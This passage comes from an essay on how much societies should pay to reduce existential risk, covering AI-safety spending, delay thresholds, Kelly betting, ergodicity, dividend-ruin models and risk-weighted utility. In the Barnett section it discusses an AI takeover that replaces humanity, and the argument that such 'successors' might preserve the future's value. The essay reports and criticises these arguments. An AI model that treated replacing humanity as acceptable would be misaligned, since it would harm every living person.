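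The calculation starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million. They infer such figures from what people will pay, or give up in wages, to avoid small risks. For example, if workers want an extra $1,000 to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 of them receive $10 million in total for one expected death. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person of about $85,000.

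How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. At Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and the danger arrives in ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and one full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should then equal the product of three numbers:

- the percentage fall in risk from 1% more spending, which is 0.275 at the best budget;
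- the remaining risk, 0.67%;
- the value of a person's remaining life, about 102 years of consumption after allowing for ten years of ageing, discounting and the cost of the programme.

The product is about 0.19, so people should spend 19 cents on safety for every dollar they consume. That is 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, with no weight on future generations. By comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%.

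Jones also ran ten million simulations that varied the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. Jones chose the ranges for these simulations, and nobody has good evidence of how much a given budget would reduce the risk. If spending could remove only a fifth of the baseline risk, the best budget would fall from 15.8% to 5.9%.

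Counting even one future generation as large as the present population raises the baseline budget to 29.5% of GDP. If the future counted for a million times as much as the remaining lives of people alive now, the budget under Jones's equations would be about 98% of GDP. Almost all the extra money would go to lowering the remaining risk from 0.67% to 0.50%.

### What can a democratic government ask for?

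Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that demands like this mean democratic governments cannot use the longtermist argument, the claim that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Many citizens reject that claim. Voters would soon remove a government that acted on it by, for example, cutting pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, or paying researchers to abandon any technology with even a very small risk.

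Shulman and Thornley think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now. They consider a ten-year American programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least five billion people, and assume the programme would lower the chance of one during the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

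If the world population is nine billion, each American would have at least a five-in-nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The programme would therefore save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the low end of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, still well above the programme's cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive.

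The weakest step is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining a large set of worlds that match the available evidence, and judging that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. This mostly restates the estimate rather than supporting it with evidence. Counting only Americans now alive, the programme would still pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 0.08 points, so the estimate leaves little room for error. However, the calculation is cautious in other ways, because it leaves out everyone in other countries and all smaller catastrophes. Shulman and Thornley also think a reduction of 0.5 points is more likely.

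They also argue that a government guided by cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one guided by longtermism, because both would adopt the most effective measures. Later measures often reduce the risk by less. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered disease escapes and spreads, and a 10% chance that it then destroys civilization, for a total risk of 1%. Halving one of these chances lowers the total risk by half a percentage point, and then halving the other lowers it by only another quarter of a point.

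Someone who values the distant future very highly would still accept almost any sacrifice for that last quarter of a point. The argument is stronger as a political compromise. Longtermists can try to persuade other citizens to contribute voluntarily to projects that do little for the living, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilization. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for such projects, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. But a budget does not determine how long to delay a technology, and long delays could deprive living people of cures.

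### Would AI successors preserve the future?

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues for judging AI delay mainly by its effects on people alive today. He expects AI to bring faster medical progress and much greater prosperity, and he thinks effects over billions of years are too hard to predict to justify giving up these benefits.

Barnett also answers people who do count the distant future. An asteroid that killed everyone might leave nothing to replace humanity, but an AI system that did so would probably survive, build its own civilization and perhaps settle other stars. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be terrible for the eight billion people who died, but Earth-originating intelligence would still have a long future. If that future were as valuable as the human one, human extinction would not be ruin in the full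 sense, because later value would not be lost.

In a reply to Barnett, Denkenberger objects that the two futures would have to be almost exactly equal in value. If an AI civilization achieved 99% of the value of a human one, replacement would still destroy 1% of the future's value. If welfare stayed constant for a billion years, that loss would equal 10 million years of welfare.

Barnett answers that preventing an AI takeover now might only postpone it. The benefit would then be a period of extra human control that is very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger replies that this argument works only if humanity is certain to lose control eventually, because even a 1% chance of keeping it permanently would leave the stakes enormous. That seems right if a future under human control would differ in value from one under AI control. Barnett's stronger point is that people who favour delay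 need to show that it would change the eventual outcome rather than only when it happens.

Other readers question whether worthwhile successors would exist. Tremlett points out that people might misuse AI to create a disease that kills everyone before AI can maintain itself. The power stations would then fail, and the AI would stop too. Richardson suggests that AI minds might have only brief experiences, or experiences so unlike ours that they would never build a civilization. *The standard case for delaying AI*, another EA Forum post, accepts that a utilitarian could consistently favour delay if AI systems would have no morally valuable consciousness, or if misaligned ones would cause immense suffering.

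The successor argument matters only to someone who counts future beings. On a strict person-affecting view, AI successors count for no more than unborn humans do, and the question is how many living people AI would save or kill. Barnett thinks a ten-year delay would lead to nearly a billion deaths. But at present death rates, about 620 million people would die in that time, and AI could not save them all. Guthmann notes that drugs usually take at least seven years to win approval, even if AI could invent them instantly. He adds that Barnett cannot treat harms as unpredictable while assuming that benefits are guaranteed.

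### How much risk is worth a year?

Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would reject a ten-year delay that cut it by one. His break-even rate is therefore between 0.1 and 10 percentage points per year of delay.

Grace (2025), in *Winning the power to lose*, argued that AI risk puts most people on the same side, since everyone benefits from a great future and from staying alive. Barnett replied that people also disagree about values, such as how bad it would be to delay medicines that could save their ageing parents. Another commenter, Logan Riggs, reasoned that about 1% of people die each year, so a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts AI risk by more than one percentage point. Michael Dickens pointed out that this ignores people not yet born, and Riggs agreed that counting them would drastically lower the threshold.

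Another participant in the debate set the threshold at 0.1 points, partly because a war or pandemic during the delay might leave AI under worse control. Without such outside dangers, they would lower it to 0.002 points. A critic doubted that any government would knowingly accept even a 0.1% risk of extinction to get advanced AI a year sooner, and guessed that society would endorse something closer to 0.01%.

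The table compares these thresholds with two from the models.

| Basis for the threshold | Cut in risk that justifies a one-year delay, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Bostrom's 2026 model, with 10% yearly safety progress and no discounting | about 2 |
| Riggs, counting all living people equally | 1 |
| Riggs, for someone who cares mainly about their young children | 0.1, or possibly 0.02 |
| A commenter's overall judgement | 0.1 |
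| A critic's guess at what society would endorse | 0.01 |
| The same commenter, ignoring outside dangers | 0.002 |
| Loss of reachable galaxies alone, on Ord's figures | 0.00000002 |

A five-year pause that halved a 10% risk would only just meet Riggs's threshold of one point a year, but it would be ten times the threshold of 0.1 points. Barnett's opposition to a pause also rests on the factual claims that the risk of extinction from AI is already very low and that delay would barely reduce it, because technologies mostly become safer through widespread use. If he is right, a pause might fail even the 0.1-point test.

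## What do repeated gambles and the mathematics of insolvency show?

A government that accepts one small risk of ruin for a good enough gain will probably face a similar choice again. A rule that seems sensible for a single choice can seem reckless when people keep following it. The economist Tyler Cowen gave an extreme example in *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, an episode of his podcast Conversations with Tyler. He described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran a large cryptocurrency exchange at the time, whether he would play, and then keep playing double or nothing.

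Bankman-Fried believed that utilitarians should be neutral about risks to total welfare, and he didn't refuse the gamble. He pointed out that a second Earth might not double the total if people would eventually have settled that planet anyway. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to an enormously valuable existence. A court later convicted him of fraud. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) quotes the judge, who described him as willing to bet "the continued existence of life on earth" on a coin toss.

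Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so after 100 rounds it is about 7.2 times its starting value. But the chance of surviving all 100 rounds is 0.51^100, or about 6 in 10^30. The expected value is high only because a survivor would have 2^100, or about 10^30, Earths.

The time horizon makes no difference to this bet, because winning doubles the value of the future however long it is. The break-even ruin risk for a permanent improvement of 100% is 50%, and the risk here is 49%. Playing one more round therefore always raises the expected value, but someone who never stops will certainly lose everything, so there is no best plan.

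A physical limit on the number of Earths would remove this puzzle but would not make the advice much more attractive. If each Earth needs a star, Ord's upper estimate of 10^23 reachable stars allows about 76 doublings. Someone who maximises expected value should play all 76 rounds, which gives an expected value of 4.5 Earths but only a 6 in 10^23 chance of survival.

### The Kelly rule

Gamblers can avoid this problem if they can choose how much to stake. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives early but unreliable news of results over a private wire and can still bet at the original odds. At even odds, the gambler maximises expected capital by betting everything each time, but will eventually go broke.

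Suppose the gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction *f* of current capital and wins each bet with probability *q*. A win multiplies capital by 1 + *f* and a loss multiplies it by 1 − *f*. Over many bets, the logarithm of capital grows at an average rate of

*G* = *q* ln(1 + *f*) + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *f*)

per round. This is highest when *f* = 2*q* − 1. With a 51% chance of winning, the gambler should stake 2%. The table shows what happens to a starting capital of 1 after 1,000 rounds.

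| Share staked each round | Average capital | Median capital |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4% | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 7.4 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 400 million | 0 |

Larger stakes keep raising the average, but above 2% they lower the median. Kelly showed that a gambler who uses the best fraction will, with probability one, eventually move permanently ahead of anyone who uses a different fixed fraction. This result resembles the overtaking criterion for endless futures.

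The rule depends on gains and losses carrying over to later bets. Kelly also considered a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. He should bet the whole dollar each week on whatever has the highest expected return, because losing it doesn't reduce what he can bet next week.

Kelly's rule never stakes everything on an uncertain bet, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. If we applied it to the whole value of the future, it would forbid even a one-in-a-million risk of ruin, whatever the gain. It also doesn't help with Cowen's game, because it recommends staking 2% of the Earth, which nobody can do. A civilization with many independent settlements might be able to risk a few at a time, but only if a disaster in one could not spread to the others.

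### Do more rounds make a gamble better?

In *Risk and Uncertainty*, a 1963 paper, the economist Paul Samuelson recalls offering some lunch companions a coin-toss bet in which they would win $200 or lose $100. One colleague refused a single toss but offered to take 100, since he would then be almost sure to come out ahead.

Samuelson proved that accepting 100 tosses is inconsistent for someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse a single toss at every level of wealth he might reach. After 99 tosses, such a person would rather skip the last one, so he prefers 99 tosses to 100. By the same reasoning, he prefers 98 to 99, and so on down to none. The proof does not apply to someone who would accept single tosses after becoming richer.

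Someone who would accept Cowen's game whatever the number of Earths at stake cannot consistently object to playing it 100 times. Anyone who finds the 100-round game absurd must therefore reject at least one of the single rounds. Repetition helps expose an unattractive rule, but the fault is in how the rule treats a single gamble.

Samuelson made a similar objection to Kelly's rule in a 1971 paper, *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (reprinted as Samuelson, 2011). He accepted that a gambler who follows the rule will almost certainly end up richer than one who uses a different strategy. But he argued that this does not make the rule the best strategy for any finite number of rounds, because the rare cases in which it does worse may matter more. Someone who values every dollar equally should still stake everything, and someone more cautious than Kelly's gambler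 should stake less than the rule recommends. Kelly had conceded that, in a game with a fixed end, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, defends Kelly's rule for investors but agrees with Samuelson on the theory. He describes 1,000 simulations of 700 bets, in which each bet had an average profit of 14% of the stake. Gamblers who started with $1,000 and followed the rule ended with a median of $17,269, but the unluckiest ended with $18. Staking half as much raised the worst result to $145 and lowered the median to $8,043.

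Samuelson did find some truth in the idea of safety in numbers. He argued that his colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1, which would have divided the original risk instead of multiplying it. Insurance companies protect their owners in the same way, by spreading the risk of each ship among more people. Nobody can divide the risk of extinction like this, because everyone would die in the same event.

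### Averages over time

The physicist Ole Peters thinks economists go wrong when they average over possible outcomes. In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (2019), he considers a coin toss that raises a gambler's wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. Expected wealth rises by 5% a round. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9, so over time a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about 130 times the starting amount, while median wealth is about 0.5% of the starting amount. Only about 14% of gamblers finish ahead.

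Wealth in this game is not ergodic, meaning that its average over a long time does not equal its expected value. Peters argues that an expected value describes a group that shares its winnings, and that one person cannot collect the winnings of copies of themselves in parallel universes. He recommends maximising the growth rate of wealth over time, an approach now called ergodicity economics. This gives Kelly's rule when gains and losses are proportional to wealth, and the ordinary rule of maximising expected wealth when they are fixed amounts.

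A group in Copenhagen tested whether people change their behaviour in this way. Participants started with about $150 and made 312 choices between gambles with fixed stakes and 312 between gambles with proportional stakes. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports that participants were much more cautious with proportional stakes, roughly as Peters predicted.

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, offer another explanation, which is that the effects of proportional gambles are harder to work out and people tend to be more cautious when they are unsure of the odds. Doctor and colleagues also reject Peters's criticism of expected utility, arguing that the theory gives each possible outcome a weight without requiring anyone to experience the average, and that people routinely consider outcomes that never happen.

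In their counterexample, someone with $10,000 must choose between two processes that last three rounds. The first divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves less than a cent at the end. The second multiplies wealth by 10 every round, but with a one-in-10,000 chance each round of wiping out practically everything. The second gives a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. But its possible loss is so extreme that it has the lower average growth rate, so a strict growth-maximiser would choose the first process and be certain to lose almost everything.

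Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, shows that the growth rule matches expected utility in a standard investment problem only if utility is logarithmic. He also objects that Peters has not explained how the rule would apply to someone who earns, saves and spends over several stages of life.

The same gap makes the growth rule a poor guide to humanity's choices. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) claims that the approach applies to anything that grows randomly, not just money. But people enjoy welfare as they live, and later ruin cannot take it away. A civilization that dies out after a million good years is better than one that dies out tomorrow, although both end with nothing and have the same long-run growth rate.

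### Does every repeated risk end in ruin?

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that society should never accept a genuine risk of total ruin. If one small risk seems reasonable, they say, the next one will too, and enough of them make ruin certain. If each exposure carries a one in 10,000 chance of ruin, the cumulative chance reaches 50% after about 6,900 exposures and 99% after about 46,000. They would still use ordinary cost-benefit analysis for local harms, and they count most of the dangers of nuclear energy as local. They want severe limits on genetically modified organisms, which they think could cause harm that spreads worldwide.

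The arithmetic is correct if the exposures continue forever at the same risk. Ruin is not inevitable if people stop, or if the risk falls fast enough, as it can in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

Even when ruin is certain, people must still compare what they get before it happens. Suppose a policy raises each year's welfare by a fraction *q* and adds *p* to the yearly hazard rate. In a steady future with yearly welfare *v* and a combined rate *k*, keeping the policy forever changes the value of the future from *v*/*k* to *v*(1 + *q*)/(*k* + *p*), which is an improvement when *p* < *qk*. Adopting the policy for only one year gains *qv* and has an expected loss of about *pv*/*k*. This gives the same condition, so repetition doesn't change the decision in this case.

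For example, suppose the only reason to discount future welfare is a background extinction risk of one in a million a year, which makes extinction certain eventually. A policy that doubled annual welfare but added a risk of one in two million a year would shorten humanity's expected survival from a million years to about 667,000, yet raise total expected welfare by a third.

Taleb and colleagues would reject this calculation because they treat ruin as an infinite loss. That is reasonable only if the future would otherwise have infinite expected value. Even then, refusing a new technology can also risk ruin, so a precautionary government should compare the total risk of ruin under each option instead of rejecting every option that carries any.

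They also treat some natural risks as practically zero, because the Earth has survived countless small variations over three billion years. Without some cutoff, treating ruin as infinitely bad would make every conceivable risk of it decisive. But the claim that ruin is infinitely bad doesn't determine how small a risk must be before people may ignore it.

### A company that pays its owners until it fails

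Actuaries have studied a version of this problem in which the gains are paid out along the way. According to *Strategies for Dividend Distribution* (Avanzi, 2009), actuaries in the first part of the twentieth century judged insurance companies by their probability of ruin. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti criticised this approach in 1957. A company that cared only about avoiding ruin would never pay its owners anything. According to *Optimal Parisian-type dividends payments discounted by the number of claims* (2016), de Finetti was responding to the objection that in the standard model the company's surplus unrealistically grows to infinity.

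De Finetti proposed that the company maximise the expected sum of its discounted dividends until ruin. Each dividend is a near-term gain that leaves less money to absorb later losses, and ruin ends the dividends.

Suppose the company's surplus rises by *μ* per period on average, with variance *σ*², and the company fails when its surplus reaches zero. The best policy is then a barrier strategy, in which the company pays out everything above a reserve *b* and nothing while its surplus is below *b*. *On optimality of the barrier strategy in de Finetti's dividend problem* (2008) notes that a barrier is not always best for other patterns of losses, such as some with sudden large claims.

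Let *V*(*w*) be the expected discounted dividends of a company with surplus *w*, and let *δ* be the discount rate. Below the barrier, the expected growth in the company's value must exactly offset discounting, so

(*σ*²/2)*V*″ + *μV*′ = *δV*.

The solutions combine *e*^(*rw*) and *e*^(*sw*), where *r* and *s* are the positive and negative roots of

(*σ*²/2)*x*² + *μx* − *δ* = 0.

A company with no surplus has failed, so *V*(0) = 0. At the barrier, an extra pound goes straight to the owners, so *V*′(*b*) = 1. These two conditions give

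*V*(*w*) = (*e*^(*rw*) − *e*^(*sw*)) / (*re*^(*rb*) − *se*^(*sb*)).

The reserve *b* appears only in the denominator, so the best reserve makes the denominator as small as possible. Setting its derivative to zero gives *r*²*e*^(*rb*) = *s*²*e*^(*sb*), and therefore

*b* = 2 ln(−*s*/*r*) / (*r* − *s*).

Gerber and Shiu, in *On Optimal Dividends*, give the same formula, which also appears in their earlier paper *Optimal Dividends* (2004).

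### What patience buys

In the next table, *μ* and *σ* are both 1, so a reserve of 1 equals the average profit from one period. A company that starts with its best reserve, *b*, lasts an average of (*e*^(2*b*) − 1)/2 − *b* periods before ruin.

| Discount rate per period | Effective horizon | Best reserve | Mean time to ruin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 periods | 3.6 | about 600 periods |
| 0.5% | 200 periods | 6.0 | 76,000 periods |
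| 0.05% | 2,000 periods | 8.3 | 7.9 million periods |

Dividing the discount rate by ten adds only about 2.3 periods' profit to the reserve but makes the company last roughly a hundred times as long. The company fails only when its losses exceed its profits by enough to use up the reserve, and the chance of this falls exponentially as the reserve grows.

The hundredfold increase follows from the cost and benefit of a slightly larger reserve. Holding back one more pound costs the owners *δ* per period, because they receive it later. At low discount rates, a company holding the optimal reserve is worth about 1/*δ*. If its hazard rate is *h*, a small addition to the reserve cuts the hazard at a rate of 2*h* per pound, which is worth 2*h*/*δ*. The cost and benefit are equal when *h* = *δ*²/2. The company should therefore tolerate a hazard rate proportional to the square of its discount rate,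 which falls to a hundredth when the discount rate falls to a tenth.

By contrast, the break-even risk for a single gamble under the basic rule falls only in proportion to the discount rate. The company gains more from patience because it can keep making itself safer at low cost.

Ruin is still certain at any positive discount rate, because a company that pays out everything above a fixed reserve will eventually suffer a run of losses long enough to use up that reserve. Even at a discount rate of one in a billion, the best reserve is only about 21. A company with that reserve would last around 2 × 10^18 periods on average.

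A company could have a good chance of lasting forever if its owners accepted smaller dividends. Suppose the owners discount future dividends at 5% and the company starts with a surplus of 3.6. Whenever its surplus is above that level, it pays dividends at a rate of 0.9 per period, slightly below its average profit. By Gerber and Shiu's formulas, the company has about a 99% chance of never failing, but its expected discounted dividends are 19% lower than under the policy that makes ruin certain, which its owners would therefore prefer. Someone who counted all future dividends equally would prefer the smaller payments, because their expected total is infinite.

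Gerber and Shiu also report in the abstract of their 2004 paper that, below the best reserve, the company's value behaves like a risk-averse person's utility function, even though the owners care only about expected dividends. At a 5% discount rate, an extra pound is worth about £35 to a company on the verge of failure, but only £1 to one at its barrier. A company with a surplus of 1 should refuse to play double or nothing with it unless the chance of winning is above 85%, because doubling the surplus raises the company's value by only 18%, while losing it destroys all of that value. In Cowen's game, by contrast, winning is supposed to double the value of everything, so expected value favours playing at 51%.

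### How humanity differs from a company

In the model, safety requires little sacrifice because losses build up gradually and a larger reserve can absorb them. Food stocks and refuges could similarly protect people from many disasters, but humanity may also face sudden disasters that would end it however large its reserves were. A constant hazard of this kind lowers the best reserve in the same way as a higher discount rate. For a company that discounts at 0.05%, adding a 0.1% chance of sudden ruin per period lowers the best reserve from 8.3 to 7.2 and the mean survival time from 7.9 million periods to just under 1,000.

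Companies can also recover in ways that humanity cannot, because extinction leaves nobody to provide new capital or start again. *Optimal dividends and capital injection under dividend restrictions* considers owners who can either add capital or close the company and receive its value. Albrecher, Gerber and Shiu, in *The optimal dividend barrier in the Gamma-Omega model*, point out that some companies keep trading even when they are technically ruined.

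A company's owners can invest in other companies and reinvest their dividends, so it may be reasonable for them to let one company eventually fail. Humanity has no other civilization to fall back on, as far as anyone knows, and people today can't invest their welfare and pass it on with interest to those who would have lived later. The discount rate that suits an investor is therefore not evidence of how much weight later generations deserve.

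The simplest dividend model also assumes that the only harm from ruin is the end of dividends. Gerber, Shiu and Smith's *Maximizing Dividends without Bankruptcy* compares this with a model in which shareholders must also cover the company's remaining losses. For humanity, the suffering and deaths of people alive at the time would similarly add to the loss of the future.

Finally, nobody knows humanity's equivalents of average profit and variance, which a company can estimate from its past accounts. Errors in these numbers can greatly change the expected time to ruin. If the most patient company in the table kept its reserve of 8.3 but the true variance was twice its estimate, its mean time to ruin would be about 4,000 periods instead of 7.9 million.

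## Does aversion to risk add to the weight on ruin?

A government can refuse to risk ruin without being risk-averse, because the basic rule already favours refusing when the future is valuable enough. A risk-averse government would also give up some expected welfare to avoid a gamble. However, risk aversion does not always strengthen the case for caution, because some kinds favour taking the chance.

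### Valuing extra welfare less and less

Economists usually represent risk aversion with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of something adds less utility than the one before. Jones applied one to consumption and found that greater curvature usually made people accept less risk from AI. A planner could also apply one to the total welfare in history.

Suppose a risk-averse planner gives each possible history a score of −1/*W*, where *W* is all the welfare in it, including the past. Let the past be worth 1,000 years of present-day welfare and the future a million. An extra year of present-day welfare then raises the score by about 1/*W*², or a trillionth, while losing the future lowers it by about a thousandth. The planner would therefore accept a ruin risk of at most one in a billion to gain the extra year, compared with one in a million for a risk-neutral planner. Doubling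 the length of the future halves the risk-neutral limit but cuts the risk-averse one to a quarter.

The result changes if ruin may come soon no matter what the government does. The table shows the highest extra risk each planner would accept for a one-year gain.

| Chance of ruin soon anyway | Risk-neutral planner | Risk-averse planner |
|---|---|---|
| None | one in a million | one in a billion |
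| 0.1% | one in a million | one in a million |
| One in six | one in 830,000 | one in 5,000 |

The gain arrives whether or not humanity survives, and the risk-averse planner values an extra year about a million times as much if history is about to end as if it will last another million years. The planner therefore treats the gain as a kind of insurance and accepts more danger to get it. With a one-in-six background risk, lengthening the future hardly changes how much danger the planner accepts, because the planner's utility, −1/*W*, can never rise above zero.

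### Weitzman's dismal theorem

*On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) showed that the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption can be infinite when utility is a concave function of consumption and nobody knows how bad a catastrophe could be. Economists call this the dismal theorem.

If the curvature of utility, *η*, is 2, each tenfold fall in a person's consumption multiplies the good an extra pound does them by 100. At a hundredth of their present consumption, the pound does 10,000 times as much good as it does now. Its expected value is finite only if the probabilities of larger and larger falls eventually shrink fast enough to offset this increase.

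The expected value is finite if the logarithm of consumption follows a normal distribution, but infinite if the distribution has a fat tail. In a fat tail, the probability of extreme outcomes approaches zero more slowly than exponentially. For example, if the chance of at least *n* tenfold falls in consumption is proportional to 1/*n*³, eleven or more falls are only about 25% less likely than ten or more. Worse outcomes then contribute more and more to the expected value.

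Weitzman's theorem needs three main assumptions:

- Uncertainty has a fat tail. Weitzman argued that this is normal for rare disasters, because past experience can never fully settle the probability of events far outside it.
- Relative risk aversion, which is *η* in this example, stays above some positive level however poor people become.
- Nothing known in advance limits the damage, so consumption could fall arbitrarily close to zero.

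Climate change was Weitzman's main example. Without feedback, doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the Earth by about 1.2°C. With a feedback strength of *f*, the warming is 1.2/(1 − *f*), which is 10°C if *f* is 0.88. Warming may also release greenhouse gases from soils. Torn and Harte estimated in 2006 that this adds about 0.067 to *f*, which raises the result to 22.6°C. Small errors in *f* therefore change the result greatly when *f* is already high. In 2009 Weitzman put the chance of more than 10°C of warming over about two centuries at 5%, and of more than 20°C at 1%, but he called these numbers "wildly uncertain".

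Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but objected that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations don't meet. Nordhaus (2011), in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change*, stressed that the theorem requires special conditions on people's preferences as well as on the uncertainty. If people could always count on some minimum level of consumption, for example, an extra pound would have a finite expected value however fat the tail. An infinite expected loss is also a poor guide to policy, because if climate change and engineered diseases both had one, a government couldn't use it to decide how to divide its budget between them.

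Replying to critics, Weitzman (2011) said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. He described how the expected loss from extreme outcomes depends on how fast their probabilities fall relative to how fast damages rise. If probabilities fall slowly, the worst outcomes can account for most of the expected loss, even when it is finite.

In his original paper, Weitzman also proposed keeping the answer finite by using a figure like the value of a statistical life, but for the end of civilization or the natural world. He expected the figure to be very large, and the results depend heavily on it.

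Jones's figures show why some limit makes sense. With *η* at 2 and today's consumption set at 1, yearly welfare is 7 − 1/*c*, which reaches zero, the same as death, when consumption falls to a seventh of its present level. Below that level, life counts as worse than death, and welfare falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. If extinction is the worst possible outcome, an extra pound can be worth at most 49 times what it is today, and a catastrophe can destroy at most *V*. With this cap, the discount rate matters again because it helps determine *V*, whereas Weitzman argued that fat tails could outweigh discounting.

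The theorem's point about evidence holds even without risk aversion. Suppose someone is 99% confident that a technology's risk of ruin is one in a billion, but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is one in 10,000. The average risk, weighted by those probabilities, is about one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the pessimistic estimate.

### Giving worse outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak allows another kind of risk aversion, in which people can value every unit of welfare equally and still give more weight to worse outcomes. Her theory, risk-weighted expected utility, builds up a gamble's value in steps. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out the procedure. Start with the worst outcome, then add each improvement on the way to the best outcome, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that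 well. For three outcomes worth *u*₁, *u*₂ and *u*₃, from worst to best, with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the value is

*u*₁ + *r*(*p*₂ + *p*₃) × (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *r*(*p*₃) × (*u*₃ − *u*₂).

If *r*(*x*) = *x*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², improvements that are unlikely to happen count for much less.

When extinction is the worst outcome and survival is otherwise certain, squaring the probability of survival doubles the weight on a small risk of ruin. The break-even risk for a one-year gain in a million-year future falls from one in a million to one in two million. This change is small compared with the effect of counting a longer future. If humanity's chance of survival is already below 50%, squaring gives the extra risk less weight than expected utility does.

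A future worse than extinction changes the result more radically. Let a good long future be worth 100, extinction 0 and a terrible long future −100. Suppose that if humanity survives, it has a 60% chance of the good future and a 40% chance of the terrible one. With a 50% chance of extinction, the probabilities are 30% for the good future and 20% for the terrible one, and the risk-weighted value is

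−100 + 0.8² × 100 + 0.3² × 100 = −27.

The weight on the good future has fallen from 30% to 9%, while the weight on the terrible future has risen from 20% to 36%. The table shows what happens as extinction becomes more likely.

| Chance of extinction | Good future | Terrible future | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36% | 24% | 12 | −29.3 |
| 50% | 30% | 20% | 10 | −27 |
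| 60% | 24% | 16% | 8 | −23.7 |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Someone who maximises expected value wants extinction to be less likely, but the risk-averse person in this example wants it to be more likely.

### Pettigrew's argument for extinction

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew 2022) applies this theory to a choice between two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the risk of extinction, and the Quiet End Foundation works towards a painless end to humanity. A donation to either changes the chance of extinction this century by one in 100,000, and the probabilities of the other outcomes rise or fall in proportion.

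Pettigrew measures value in years of extremely happy life and considers four possible futures.

| Future | Value | Probability without a donation |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy, for 10 billion people over a billion years | 10^19 | one in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | one in 10 million |

Under expected utility, a donation to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion happy years, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. But suppose the donor is moderately risk-averse and uses *r*(*x*) = *x*^1.5, which is enough to prefer seeing 36 new species of bird for certain to an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The weight on the happy future then falls to one in 32 million and the weight on the miserable one rises to one in 6.7 million, so the donor should choose the Quiet End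 Foundation.

Pettigrew also argues that even people who are not risk-averse may have to make this choice. He imagines a climber leading a roped group of eight up a dangerous slope, with no chance to consult the others. Three of the eight would rather turn back, and he thinks the leader should descend. If decisions that could harm others should give extra weight to the most cautious of them, and most people are risk-averse, then perhaps anyone choosing on humanity's behalf should choose as a risk-averse person would. Pettigrew does not recommend extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the moral theory behind the argument, and he remains undecided.

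The result holds for different values of the background risk of extinction and the size of the donation's effect, but it depends heavily on how unlikely the happy future is. Let *g* be the probability of the happy future, *m* that of the miserable one and *k* the exponent in *r*. If the two futures are equally extreme and far outweigh everything else, a small increase in extinction risk looks good when *m* is greater than about *g*^*k*. In the table, *m* is always a hundredth of *g*.

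| Chance of the long happy future | Exponent above which extinction looks better |
|---|---|
| one in 100,000 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 2.0 |
| 10% | 3.0 |
| 50% | 7.7 |

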